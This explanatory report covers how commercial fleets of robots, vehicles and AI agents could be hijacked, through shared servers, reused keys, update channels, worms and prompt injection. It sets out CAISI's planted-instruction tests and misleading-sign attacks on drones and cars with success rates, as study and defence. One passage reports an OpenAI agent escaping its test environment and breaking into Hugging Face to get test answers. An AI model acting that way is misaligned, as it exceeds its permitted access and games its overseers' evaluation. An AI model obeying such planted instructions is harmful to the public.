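# Hijacked fleets: how attackers could turn commercial robots, drones and trading agents against the public

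## What counts as turning a commercial fleet into a weapon

A commercial fleet is a large group of machines or programs that run under one operator or vendor and share software, servers or credentials. Robotaxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and automated trading programs (trading bots) all come in fleets. Usually nobody steers the individual units. Each one is, or contains, an AI agent, which is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each action. Some of these fleets are now large. In November 2026 the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled all its driverless vehicles, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number at 4,488.

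Sharing driving software keeps commercial fleets affordable, because the company only has to write and repair it once. But an outsider who gets control of something the units share may control many of them at once, and could then use ordinary commercial equipment to block streets, spy on people, empty accounts or, at worst, run somebody over.

### The parts of a fleet

A robotaxi is a car with cameras and other sensors, on-board computers, and electronic control of the steering and brakes. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, divides such a robot into seven components. The perception module produces observations of the surroundings. The planning module uses the task and those observations to make a plan, the policy module picks the next action, and the control module converts that action into movements the hardware can make.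 The execution module drives the motors, and middleware carries messages between all the components. The seventh component is everything outside the robot's body, such as cloud services, communication links and suppliers' software.

The AI model that makes decisions may fill one of those slots or several. In some robots, a language model writes a plan and conventional software executes it. In others, a single model turns camera images and words directly into actions. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this difference matters for security, because a written plan lets engineers check what the robot is about to do, and a single model may never produce one.

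Trading bots are software and have no physical body. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools. Newer trading bots fit this description, and their tools would be things like a price feed and the power to place an order. Older bots follow fixed rules and contain no such model, though they hold the same sort of credentials.

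An operator monitors, commands and updates its fleet through servers called the fleet backend. The units send it camera images, positions and fault reports, and it sends them trips and instructions. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they protect this link and what their remote staff can do. Waymo replied that it encrypts all traffic between its cars and support systems and that each end must prove its identity to the other. Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a private wireless network that only authorized devices can join. These are the companies' own accounts, and most of the seven withheld details as confidential, though Waymo cited an outside audit of its remote assistance that covered cybersecurity.

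Over-the-air updates, which send new software to machines remotely, also go through the backend. They are the operator's main way of repairing a fleet, but a repair can reach every car and still not work. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had fully deployed a fix for robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. A year later the US road-safety regulator opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents came after that date.

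Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person per 43 cars. They answer questions from the driving software rather than watching the cars drive, and the software can reject their answers.

Companies differ on how much remote control they allow. Gerardo Interiano of the driverless-truck company Aurora told Markey that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate an Aurora truck remotely (*Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla lets staff take direct control as a last resort, from a standstill and at up to 10 mph. In China, Baidu and WeRide employ remote operators who can drive the cars, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

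Interiano concluded from Aurora's design that outsiders can't drive the trucks remotely either. That seems right for the remote-assistance link, provided the design works as he described it. But the safeguard is software that rejects unsafe advice, and at any company that replaces its driving software remotely, that safeguard is only as trustworthy as the update channel.

### Two ordinary commands

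In December 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco. City officials asked residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo paused its service there. The company directed its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

The blog post doesn't explain the mechanics, but Waymo's other descriptions make the likely sequence fairly clear. Staff decide to clear the streets. The backend sends the instruction over the encrypted link, and the car verifies that it comes from Waymo's servers. To find a place to stop, the driving software's perception system detects the kerb and a passing cyclist, and its planning system chooses a gap. The control software then turns the plan into steering and braking, and the car reports its location.

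The command passes two checks, one on where it came from and one on whether the car can carry it out safely at that moment. Neither shows that the person at the console had the right to give it.

Vehicles also send requests to people. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. Its software sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close, and the worker answers after looking at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of the scene. A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds each way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad. The software controls the car throughout, whether driving or waiting, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. If the connection drops, the car is supposed to find a place to pull over.

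A user might type an instruction telling a trading bot to sell a holding if its price falls by five per cent. The bot's software combines that instruction with the developer's standing instructions and other information the job needs, such as prices, the account balance and perhaps some news. When the price drops, the model selects the tool that places an order. The software attaches the user's credential, and the exchange checks the credential and the balance, then fills the order.

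A robotaxi can detect a cyclist with its own sensors and reject a command to hit them, but an exchange has no similar way to check what the user wanted. Unless somebody set limits in advance, a valid credential is almost the only protection. The trading bot is also vulnerable because, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, agents of this kind generally combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input, so the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

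### Hijacking, and four things that resemble it

Hijacking here means taking over an agent or fleet so that it acts for someone other than its rightful operator. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" more narrowly, for attacks in which someone plants instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read. In its tests, researchers give the agent a legitimate task that exposes it to the planted text, and count it as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. The broader definition also covers an attacker who takes control by logging in as an employee, breaking into the backend or slipping altered software into an update.

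A malfunction can look identical to a hijacking to bystanders. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Nobody had taken control of the cars, so this was not a hijacking. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish safety failures, which include innocent faults, from security failures, which require an adversary, but note that the physical result can be exactly the same. Whether an event like the robotaxi outage in Wuhan counts as a hijacking therefore depends on its cause.

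Misuse by the rightful owner also falls outside the definition, because nobody has taken control from the owner. A trader who has his own bot place orders he means to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand, is manipulating the market but hasn't hijacked the bot. Employees are a harder case. If a remote assistance worker uses a company login to follow a former partner through the cars' cameras, the worker has hijacked part of the fleet, even though nobody broke in, because the rightful operator is the company.

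Some agents do damage without an attacker. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that it was trying to get the answers to a test its own operator had set. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to CAISI's notice, gives a more ordinary example, in which an airline's customer-service agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. CAISI likewise separates uncompromised models that still threaten security from models under attack and from models with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that somebody built in on purpose. A backdoor is best thought of as a potential hijacking, which takes place when the person who planted it, or someone who finds it, uses it.

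Finally, an attacker can buy machines. If a group buys twenty drones and injures people with them, the group is the operator and has not taken over anyone's fleet. It also has only those twenty drones. A hijacker gets a whole fleet without paying for it, along with the fleet's permits and the public's habit of ignoring it. Controls on sales, which may help against buyers, therefore do little against hijackers.

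Under this definition, jamming a fleet's radio link is strictly sabotage, because the jammer never commands the vehicles. But jamming may immobilise as many vehicles as ordering them to stop, and passengers are stranded either way, so anyone planning defences should include it.

### The four questions of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what access they have, what they could do with it and what harm would follow. Security engineers treat these questions separately because a change in one answer can leave the others unchanged or invalidate them.

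Liu and colleagues describe a range of attacker access. At the low end, an attacker can only talk to the robot, place objects in front of it and watch the results. An attacker with more access knows something of the robot's design, or has the model's internal parameters or training data. A "system-level" attacker can reach network links, credentials, cloud services or the messages that robots send one another. Physical closeness is a separate condition, since a misleading sign works only where a camera can see it.

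They write an attack as a tuple, ⟨*B*₀, *M*, *P*, *E*⟩. *B*₀ is the first trust boundary the attacker breaches, *M* the technique, *P* the path by which the damage spreads through the system and *E* the final effect. Identifying *B*₀ matters because the same crash can call for different defences. A robot that crashes because it obeyed a printed sign it read correctly needs better rules about whose words count as orders, while one that crashes because someone corrupted its camera image needs more robust perception. The tuple does not include the attacker's identity, which the authors recommend recording separately.

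A stolen remote assistance login illustrates these questions. The attacker, who might be a thief or a resentful former employee, has access to one account. Waymo and Tesla both protect such accounts with a hardware-based second login step. A Waymo account mostly lets its user give advice that the car may refuse, while a Tesla account lets its user, in rare cases, move a stationary car slowly. Both companies' systems assign staff to particular requests, so the intruder can't choose which cars to access. The harm would probably be a few cars in the wrong place and some views of the street. If the same thief had access to the backend instead, every car that accepts its instructions could be affected, and the harm would need a new estimate.

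Published research has focused on single machines. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve cameras and other sensors and 29 involve the interface that turns a model's output into action, with some records counted under both. Networks and communication between robots, which link separate machines into a fleet, got far less attention. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure what researchers study, which may not match what attackers do.

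### The main kinds of harm

Stopping a fleet is the easiest attack, because most of these machines already stop when something goes wrong. A stopped robotaxi is dangerous if it blocks an ambulance, though harmless in a car park. When a Waymo was in the way at the scene of a shooting, a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into it and nearly a minute more, in contact with the company, to switch off the self-driving system and drive it to a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The whole episode took under three minutes. At three minutes each, 4,488 cars would take one officer more than nine days of nonstop work, and somebody at Waymo would have to answer every call. This estimate is crude because the cars are spread over several cities with many officers, but it gives a sense of how the nuisance grows with the fleet.

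Collision is the harm people fear most, but it is probably harder to cause than other harms, at least where the driving software actually refuses unsafe advice. An attacker would have to defeat or deceive that software. Deception can lead to compounding errors. Liu and colleagues explain that a wrong observation leads to a wrong movement, which changes what the machine sees next and makes the error grow.

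An attacker could use a fleet for surveillance without controlling how the vehicles move. Waymo's remote staff can view a car's exterior cameras live and rewind the recording. Tesla's can talk with passengers over two-way audio, but Motional gives its remote staff no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin. An intruder with a remote worker's view could watch a street or a passenger while the car kept driving normally, which makes this harm the hardest to notice.

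Theft covers goods in a delivery robot, customers' data and, above all, money, as in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. An intruder could use the same access to disrupt a market, which can harm different people. If the intruder made thousands of bots sell the same thing at once, the price could fall for everyone who held it, including people who had never used a bot. This could happen even if the intruder kept none of the money.

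The fleet's computers are themselves useful to an attacker. CAISI staff tested an agent built on a 2024 model by planting instructions to download and run an untrusted program, or to send a personalised email with a suspect link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied. An attacker who can run programs on one machine can use it to attack others, and the victims may have no connection with the fleet or its operator.

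## How one weakness can reach every machine in a fleet

A shared failure is a fault or breach that hits many machines at once because they depend on the same thing. In a commercial fleet, this may be a server, a secret key, an update channel or a part from one supplier. Some machines can also infect others nearby directly.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and each has a one per cent chance of being hijacked in a given year. On average, the company loses ten robots a year. If attackers have to break into each robot separately, most years will be close to that average, and a year with more than 20 losses will be very rare. But if the one per cent is the chance that an attacker breaks into a server that controls every robot, the company will usually lose nothing, and about once a century it will lose all 1,000 robots together. The average is the same in both cases, but a few years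 without a hijacking are much weaker evidence of security in the second, since the company has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. One per cent is also probably too low for the server, because attackers have more reason to target a server that controls 1,000 robots than a single robot.

Most of the public cases involve consumer machines such as vacuum cleaners, which researchers can afford to buy and take apart. These cases show how fleets fail together, but they are weak evidence of how often robotaxi companies make the same mistakes. Malicious attackers were clearly behind only three of the public cases: the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums, the Viasat modems and the Mirai botnet. The others are demonstrations by researchers and one accident.

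### A backend that does not check ownership

A phone on a train can't normally connect directly to a vacuum cleaner at home, so the manufacturer puts a server between them. According to TechSpot, commands sent to a smart device from outside the home Wi-Fi almost always go through the cloud. The vacuum stays connected to the server and carries out the commands it sends. The server therefore has to check who each user is and, separately, which machines that user may command.

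In early 2026, the servers of the Chinese dronemaker DJI checked which customer was connecting but not whether the machine belonged to that customer. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used the AI coding tool Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI, then wrote his own app. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he connected with his own vacuum's token, the data that identifies a customer to DJI's servers, and the servers also gave him access to thousands of machines belonging to other people.

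Press reports put the number of devices at 6,700, about 7,000 or more than 10,000, but these figures all seem to describe the same access. While a reporter watched, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. The Verge rounded this up to roughly 7,000. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* gives "nearly 7,000", and *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes that figure from Popular Science. The total exceeds 10,000 only when it includes DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, though one widely quoted post on X described all 10,000 as robots. The laptop could presumably list only machines that sent a message while it was running, so the number of Romos at risk may have been higher.

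Azdoufal did much less than the flaw allowed. He told The Verge that he had tried the remote control and live camera with a friend. In the demonstration, on 10 February, he used a serial number to look up a vacuum owned by one of the reporter's colleagues. He correctly saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. He could not steer that vacuum or use its camera and microphone, because DJI had already blocked this. The claim that he could have driven thousands of strangers' vacuums therefore rests mainly on his own account, although DJI acknowledged that the flaw could in theory have exposed live video.

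DJI says its own staff found the flaw in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. The company installed a fix on 8 February but missed some of its servers, which it updated on 10 February. By the next morning Azdoufal's program could no longer reach any vacuum, including his own. DJI hasn't said how long the flaw existed before January. It told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later blog post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

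DJI also stressed that the Romo had always encrypted its traffic, but encryption did not address this flaw. It stops outsiders from reading a message on its way to the server, and here the server itself was sending messages to the wrong customer. The identity checks between Waymo's cars and its support systems, mentioned earlier, also don't show whether those systems could send messages to the wrong recipient.

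Outside certifiers hadn't caught the problem either. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists three security certificates that the Romo obtained in 2025, one of them at the top grade in its scheme. The descriptions mention default passwords, secure updates and audits of the device's code. A buyer could easily take these certificates as a judgement on the whole service, but the dangerous fault was in DJI's servers.

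Because the fault was there, DJI could repair it without asking owners to do anything. The company later agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo* (Hollister, 2026). DJI also fixed a flaw that let people watch a Romo's video without its PIN. In early March it was still working on another flaw, which The Verge had considered too serious to describe.

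Ecovacs vacuums had a security check in the wrong place, and intruders took control of some of the machines. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes three intrusions in American homes in May 2024, all involving the Deebot X2. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, saw in his app that a stranger was using his vacuum's camera and remote control. He reset his password and restarted the machine, but it began moving again almost immediately, and a voice shouted racist abuse from its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. On the same day, an intruder used another X2 to chase a dog around a Los Angeles home. Five days later, someone shouted slurs through an X2 in El Paso at its owner until he unplugged it.

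Nobody has publicly identified the intruders or established how many homes they entered. The incidents that owners noticed seem to have been short because the owners turned the machines off. An intruder who stayed quiet could have watched for much longer.

Ecovacs blamed "credential stuffing", in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites, so each hijacking would have been a separate break-in. But a stolen password should not have been enough, because the camera and remote control also required a four-digit PIN. In December 2023 the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had revealed that only the phone app checked this PIN, not the server or the robot, so anyone who could bypass the app could bypass the PIN. The most plausible explanation is that the attackers used stolen passwords to get into individual accounts, then got past the PIN through a flaw shared by every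 robot of that model.

Ecovacs blocked the internet address it had traced, told customers to change their passwords and said it had fixed the PIN flaw. Giese told ABC News that the fix was insufficient. The company promised owners of the X2 series a further security upgrade that November, about eleven months after the researchers had publicly described the problem.

### One key for every unit

Machines need secrets, such as a password for logging in to the backend or a key for recognising a nearby phone. Giving each unit a different secret means generating thousands of them, installing the right one at the factory and keeping records for repairs. A manufacturer can avoid that work by putting the same secret in every unit, but then anyone who buys one machine and extracts its secret has the secret for every unit.

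Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI agent to examine a Hookii Neomow robotic lawnmower and found a login for Hookii's message server that was identical across the fleet. The server was also badly protected. The researchers counted 267 mowers connected at the time and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them, but they don't report steering a stranger's mower. Hookii may well have sold more mowers than were connected.

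The access would have been useful to a burglar or stalker even if the mowers never moved. Each mower sent its position every 30 seconds without encryption and stored a three-dimensional map of the property. It also had its own mobile data connection, so an owner couldn't protect it just by securing the home network.

Someone else may have found the server before Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who discovered that at least one outside client had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They don't establish who it was, and it could have been an intruder, a contractor or another researcher. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact Hookii before publishing, and they report no fix.

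Several of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops security software for robots, and the paper's broad claim that AI has upended robot security favours that business. The finding about the shared login is narrower and doesn't depend on that claim. The speed of the work still matters, because sharing a secret across machines is riskier when looking for one takes only hours. The agent, supervised by people, helped find 38 flaws in three kinds of robot in about seven hours. The authors estimate that experts needed 33 hours for the same robots, though they didn't measure this under controlled conditions.

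Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots, made a similar choice when it built the same encryption keys into every unit. The keys encrypt the Bluetooth messages that a nearby phone sends to connect a new robot to its owner's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who published the flaw in September 2025, could take complete control of a robot from within Bluetooth range. The demonstration they released only restarted the robot. The flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids.

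Azdoufal could reach thousands of machines from a desk. These keys worked on every robot, but the attacker, or something the attacker controlled, had to be near each one. A shared key can therefore put a whole fleet at risk without letting an attacker seize it all at once.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, an earlier paper in the same series as the lawnmower study, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found another reused key, which protected the configuration files of Unitree's G1 humanoid. They concluded that opening one device exposed the files of the entire fleet. They also considered the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, so general neglect doesn't explain the reused keys. Unitree had several layers of protection but undermined some of them by using the same key for every robot.

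Unitree was slow to fix the problem. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025. In July it indicated that a fix might take years, according to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a group of security researchers in Texas. Unitree then stopped replying, and the two men went public on 20 September. Nine days later the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates still didn't solve the problem.

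*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes researcher Olivier Laflamme's three months of work on Unitree's G1, a later design that kept an essential secret in the cloud. Only Unitree's servers could unlock the key to a particular robot, which should have stopped one secret from opening every machine. But the servers unlocked it for anyone with a free account, whether or not they owned the robot. DJI's system had lacked the same ownership check. This time Unitree responded well. It added the check by 6 August 2026 and paid a total of $5,000 for Laflamme's findings. Flaws in the robot's own software were harder to repair, and SC Media found no publicly confirmed fix for the G1's EDU version as of 27 August.

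### The management and update channel

Sending a technician to each machine would cost too much, so the machines accept new software and other powerful commands through a remote channel. An intruder who gets into this channel can send those commands without exploiting a flaw in the machines themselves.

This happened to the satellite internet company Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an attacker exploited a badly configured remote-access system to reach a trusted part of the network. From there the attacker moved to the section staff used to manage customers' modems, then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

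The visible part of the attack lasted a few hours, but Viasat doesn't say when the attacker first got in. Hostile traffic began slowing the network at about 03:02 UTC. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline over roughly 45 minutes. The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyber operations, cites press reports in which American officials blamed Russia's military.

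The attacker sent the commands from the network's management layer, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as the part that controls customers' terminals so that they can communicate with the satellite. The attacker used that control to cut the terminals off. Checking where commands came from would not have protected the modems, because these commands came from the legitimate source.

The attack also disrupted remote repairs. Some modems received over-the-air updates promptly, but Viasat judged that replacing others was quicker, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to distributors. A factory reset could restore the old modems, but for a company with robots in the field, even a reset is expensive if somebody has to visit each machine. Makris warned of a related problem with Unitree robots, where an intruder could plant software that prevents a robot from installing new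 firmware.

The damage stayed within a part of the network that served mainly households and that another company ran for Viasat. Viasat's government customers and mobile users, such as those on aircraft, kept their service. This division seems to have come from a business deal rather than a security plan, but it is still good evidence for splitting a fleet into cells, each with its own keys and servers.

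Viasat found no evidence that the attacker tampered with the modems' software or used the normal update process. An attacker who did either could change how a machine behaves, not just disable it. Manufacturers usually protect against this by signing each update with a secret private key, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone who takes a machine apart finds only the public key, which can't produce new signatures.

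According to a February 2026 entry in the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency, outsiders could obtain the material that protects Unitree's updates. They could then alter an update and a robot would still accept it. The problem appeared to affect every robot Unitree was selling at the time. But according to the entry, there was no known published way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. Nobody had demonstrated taking over the fleet this way.

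A signature verifies only that an update came from the manufacturer's signing system, so an intruder who controls that system can sign malicious updates. Releasing each update to a few machines first gives the operator some chance of noticing a malicious one before the rest of the fleet installs it.

### A common supplier

Competing companies often buy the same parts. Carmakers, for instance, generally don't design their own radios and touchscreens. Harman and its competitors supply the technology, and each carmaker adapts it, making more changes in expensive models, according to Insurance Journal's *Hacked Jeep Radio Maker Says No Flaw in Other Models* (2015). A weakness in such a part could in principle affect several brands, even though none of them wrote the faulty code.

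In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a Missouri highway. They got in through its Harman radio, which had a mobile data connection and could also reach the network that carries messages between the car's electronic parts. Harman's chief executive, Dinesh Paliwal, explained in remarks quoted by Digital Trends that an intruder on this network could imitate a part allowed to send messages there.

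This was a demonstration with one car. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, lists no complaints, crashes or injuries from the flaw. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*, Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, said no unauthorized remote hack of its vehicles had ever occurred in the real world. The affected vehicles went back to the 2013 model year, so cars with the flaw had probably been on the road for a couple of years.

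Fiat Chrysler recalled 1,416,903 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company argued that an attacker needed extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. This is somewhat reassuring, but those are mostly requirements for developing an attack. Once someone has developed it, using it on a second car with the same radio may take very little extra work.

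The two remedies took effect at very different speeds. On 22 July, the mobile network provider closed the long-range route into all the cars at once. Cars within about 30 metres of an attacker remained at risk if their owners subscribed to a mobile hotspot, as roughly 3 per cent did. Removing the flaw required new software, which owners could download, have a dealer install or receive by post on a USB stick. By October 2015, 537,305 vehicles, or 38 per cent, had been repaired, rising to 80 per cent by the following July, according to Fiat Chrysler's figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). The share reached 98.6 per cent in July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

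A channel shared by every car would have helped an attacker, but it also gave the defenders their fastest way to respond. Without such channels, a company would have to mail out fixes on USB sticks.

NHTSA later investigated Harman's equipment in other brands and found that the flaw affected only Fiat Chrysler. Fortune (2016) quotes the agency's conclusion that Audi and Bentley had used several layers of security and separated the communication systems inside their cars. Sharing a supplier therefore did not lead to a shared failure, because the other carmakers had limited what a compromised radio could reach. Similarly, AI agents from different companies that run on one supplier's model may all be vulnerable to the same planted instructions (known as prompt injection), but the damage depends on what each company lets its agent do.

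### Spread from one unit to its neighbours

In the cases described so far, the attacker used a central point or attacked each machine directly. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next, so an attacker who uses one may need to break into only the first machine.

Makris and Finisterre warned that the Unitree flaw of 2025 could let one infected robot infect others nearby. The robots accepted Bluetooth messages from nearby phones so that owners could set them up easily. Because each robot also has a Bluetooth radio, an infected one could look for others in range and take them over with the keys they all shared. The attack would not need the owner's network or Unitree's backend, and it could spread between robots belonging to different companies.

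There is little evidence that this works in practice. Laflamme showed in 2026 that one G1 could attack another, but Paganini notes that he tested only two robots in the same room. *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, describes a demonstration at a conference in Shanghai in which an attack spread from one robot to others nearby, including some that weren't in use. Both were researchers' demonstrations, and neither involved anything like a working fleet.

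A worm outbreak grows if each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other before somebody cleans it, and dies out if the average is below one. Robot vacuums in detached houses would rarely be close enough to infect each other by Bluetooth. Dozens of robots in one warehouse might be, although walls, distance and differences in software would all lower the average.

Distance hardly limits an attack over the internet. The Mirai worm of 2016 infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory-set passwords. Manufacturers had used the same default passwords on whole product lines to make setup easy, and many owners never changed those passwords. Each infected device then searched the internet for more devices to infect.

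Mirai's operators assembled the devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller, and used it to flood chosen websites with traffic. In October 2016 an attack using Mirai devices disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for several hours many people couldn't reach services such as Twitter and Netflix. Most of the cameras presumably kept working, so their owners had little reason to suspect anything.

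Three young Americans pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai. Their arrest couldn't end the problem, because one of them had already published the code and other people were running their own versions. Manufacturers couldn't fix it by repairing a central server, as DJI did, because there wasn't one. Restarting a camera removed Mirai from its memory, but the worm could return within minutes unless the owner changed the password. Some models had a built-in password that owners couldn't change.

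## Steering AI agents through what they read and see

The people who reached strangers' vacuums, modems and cameras all got past a weak or missing technical control. AI agents can also be hijacked without a break-in, through a new method called prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads or sees, such as a web page, an email, a printed sign or a message from another machine, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

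The attack works because, as CAISI noted, trusted instructions and outside data generally reach the model in a single input. In ordinary software, the programmer decides which inputs count as commands, so a program that displays an email won't normally do what the email says. A language model has to infer from the content which parts of its input to act on. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in outside material, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. Models that accept camera images have the same weakness, since an image may contain words.

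Liu and colleagues doubt that filtering out malicious text would be enough, because harmless text can still come from someone who has no authority to change a robot's task. For example, a notice about a closed corridor is useful to a delivery robot, but the robot is vulnerable if anyone who can print a notice can also choose where the parcel goes.

### From input to plan to action

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces how hostile text could reach a robot's motors. In its threat model, a user gives a ground robot a task. A nearby server adds a description of the scene, notes from earlier work and the safety rules, then sends everything to a language model in the cloud, which returns a plan. The server matches the plan's steps to the robot's skills, turns them into commands and sends them to the robot, which then moves.

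Hostile text can reach a robot's cloud model in the user's request or through a camera, whose images the server turns into a written description for the model. It can also come from an outside service, such as a map or a knowledge base. If the model queries that service directly, the robot's operator never sees the response.

Several components handle the request and the plan before the robot moves, but none of them checks whether the plan is safe. The user interface can check the format of a request but not its intent. The software that assembles the package passes on whatever it receives. The server sends out any properly formatted plan without checking its speeds and destinations against safe limits. Safety therefore depends entirely on the model refusing a bad instruction, and the attacker words the instruction to avoid a refusal.

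A designer could add a check before the model, after it or on the robot. Before the model, software could label each piece of information with its source and what it may influence, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Text in a camera image could then describe a corridor but not change the robot's destination. After the model, a separate program could compare the plan with the assigned job and with fixed limits. On the robot, a fast monitor could block any movement that would cause a collision, much as Waymo's driving software can reject advice from remote staff. If a robot's model never writes out a plan, only the first and last checks are possible.

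This threat model describes a design, so it can't show how many robots on sale lack such checks. Of the 61 published defences that Liu and colleagues collected, 46 cover the interface near the end of the chain that turns a model's output into action, and only two cover memory and other background material. Memory deserves more attention, because a system that saves a false instruction may feed it back to the model on later jobs, long after the attacker has left. A collision monitor would detect this only if it caused a dangerous movement.

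### Misleading signs in front of cars and drones

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text in a robot's surroundings could override its decisions. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (January 2026), this was the first academic study of such attacks on robots and vehicles.

The researchers set three tasks. One drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to find a particular police car, and a self-driving system had to choose its next manoeuvre. OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, made the decisions. The drone images came from a simulator and the driving images from real streets.

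The imagined attacker couldn't touch the vehicle or break into its computers, but knew its task and standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand. The team designed signs to work across a set of images, then added the same signs to images they hadn't used in the design. An attempt succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

The first three rows of the table give the results for those new images. The last two rows come from a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second vehicle in its path and a printed sign in view of its camera. The "no sign" columns show how often the model gave the attacker's answer when there was no sign.

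| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

Even without a sign, InternVL made the attacker's choice on a third of the driving images, so adding the sign had a fairly modest effect there. GPT-4o rarely went wrong without a sign but was much easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better ability to read text. If they are right, a more capable model isn't automatically safer against this kind of attack.

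The headline figures differ slightly. For drone landing, UC Santa Cruz gives 68.1 per cent, while the paper gives 72.8 per cent for the images used to design the signs. Both figures support the same conclusion.

In the corridor, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the risk of a crash, then told the car to go forward because of the sign. The team also simulated a drone's full landing approach, with changing angles and light. The drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but on the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs when there was one. This is stronger evidence than a result on still images because the sign misled the drone even as its view changed.

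Cruder signs, with messages in plain black and white, misled GPT-4o only 25.5 per cent of the time in the landing task, so an attacker would probably have to practise on the right model first. The tests also had no separate collision check, which might have rejected the same instruction, and they did not include a commercial robotaxi or delivery drone.

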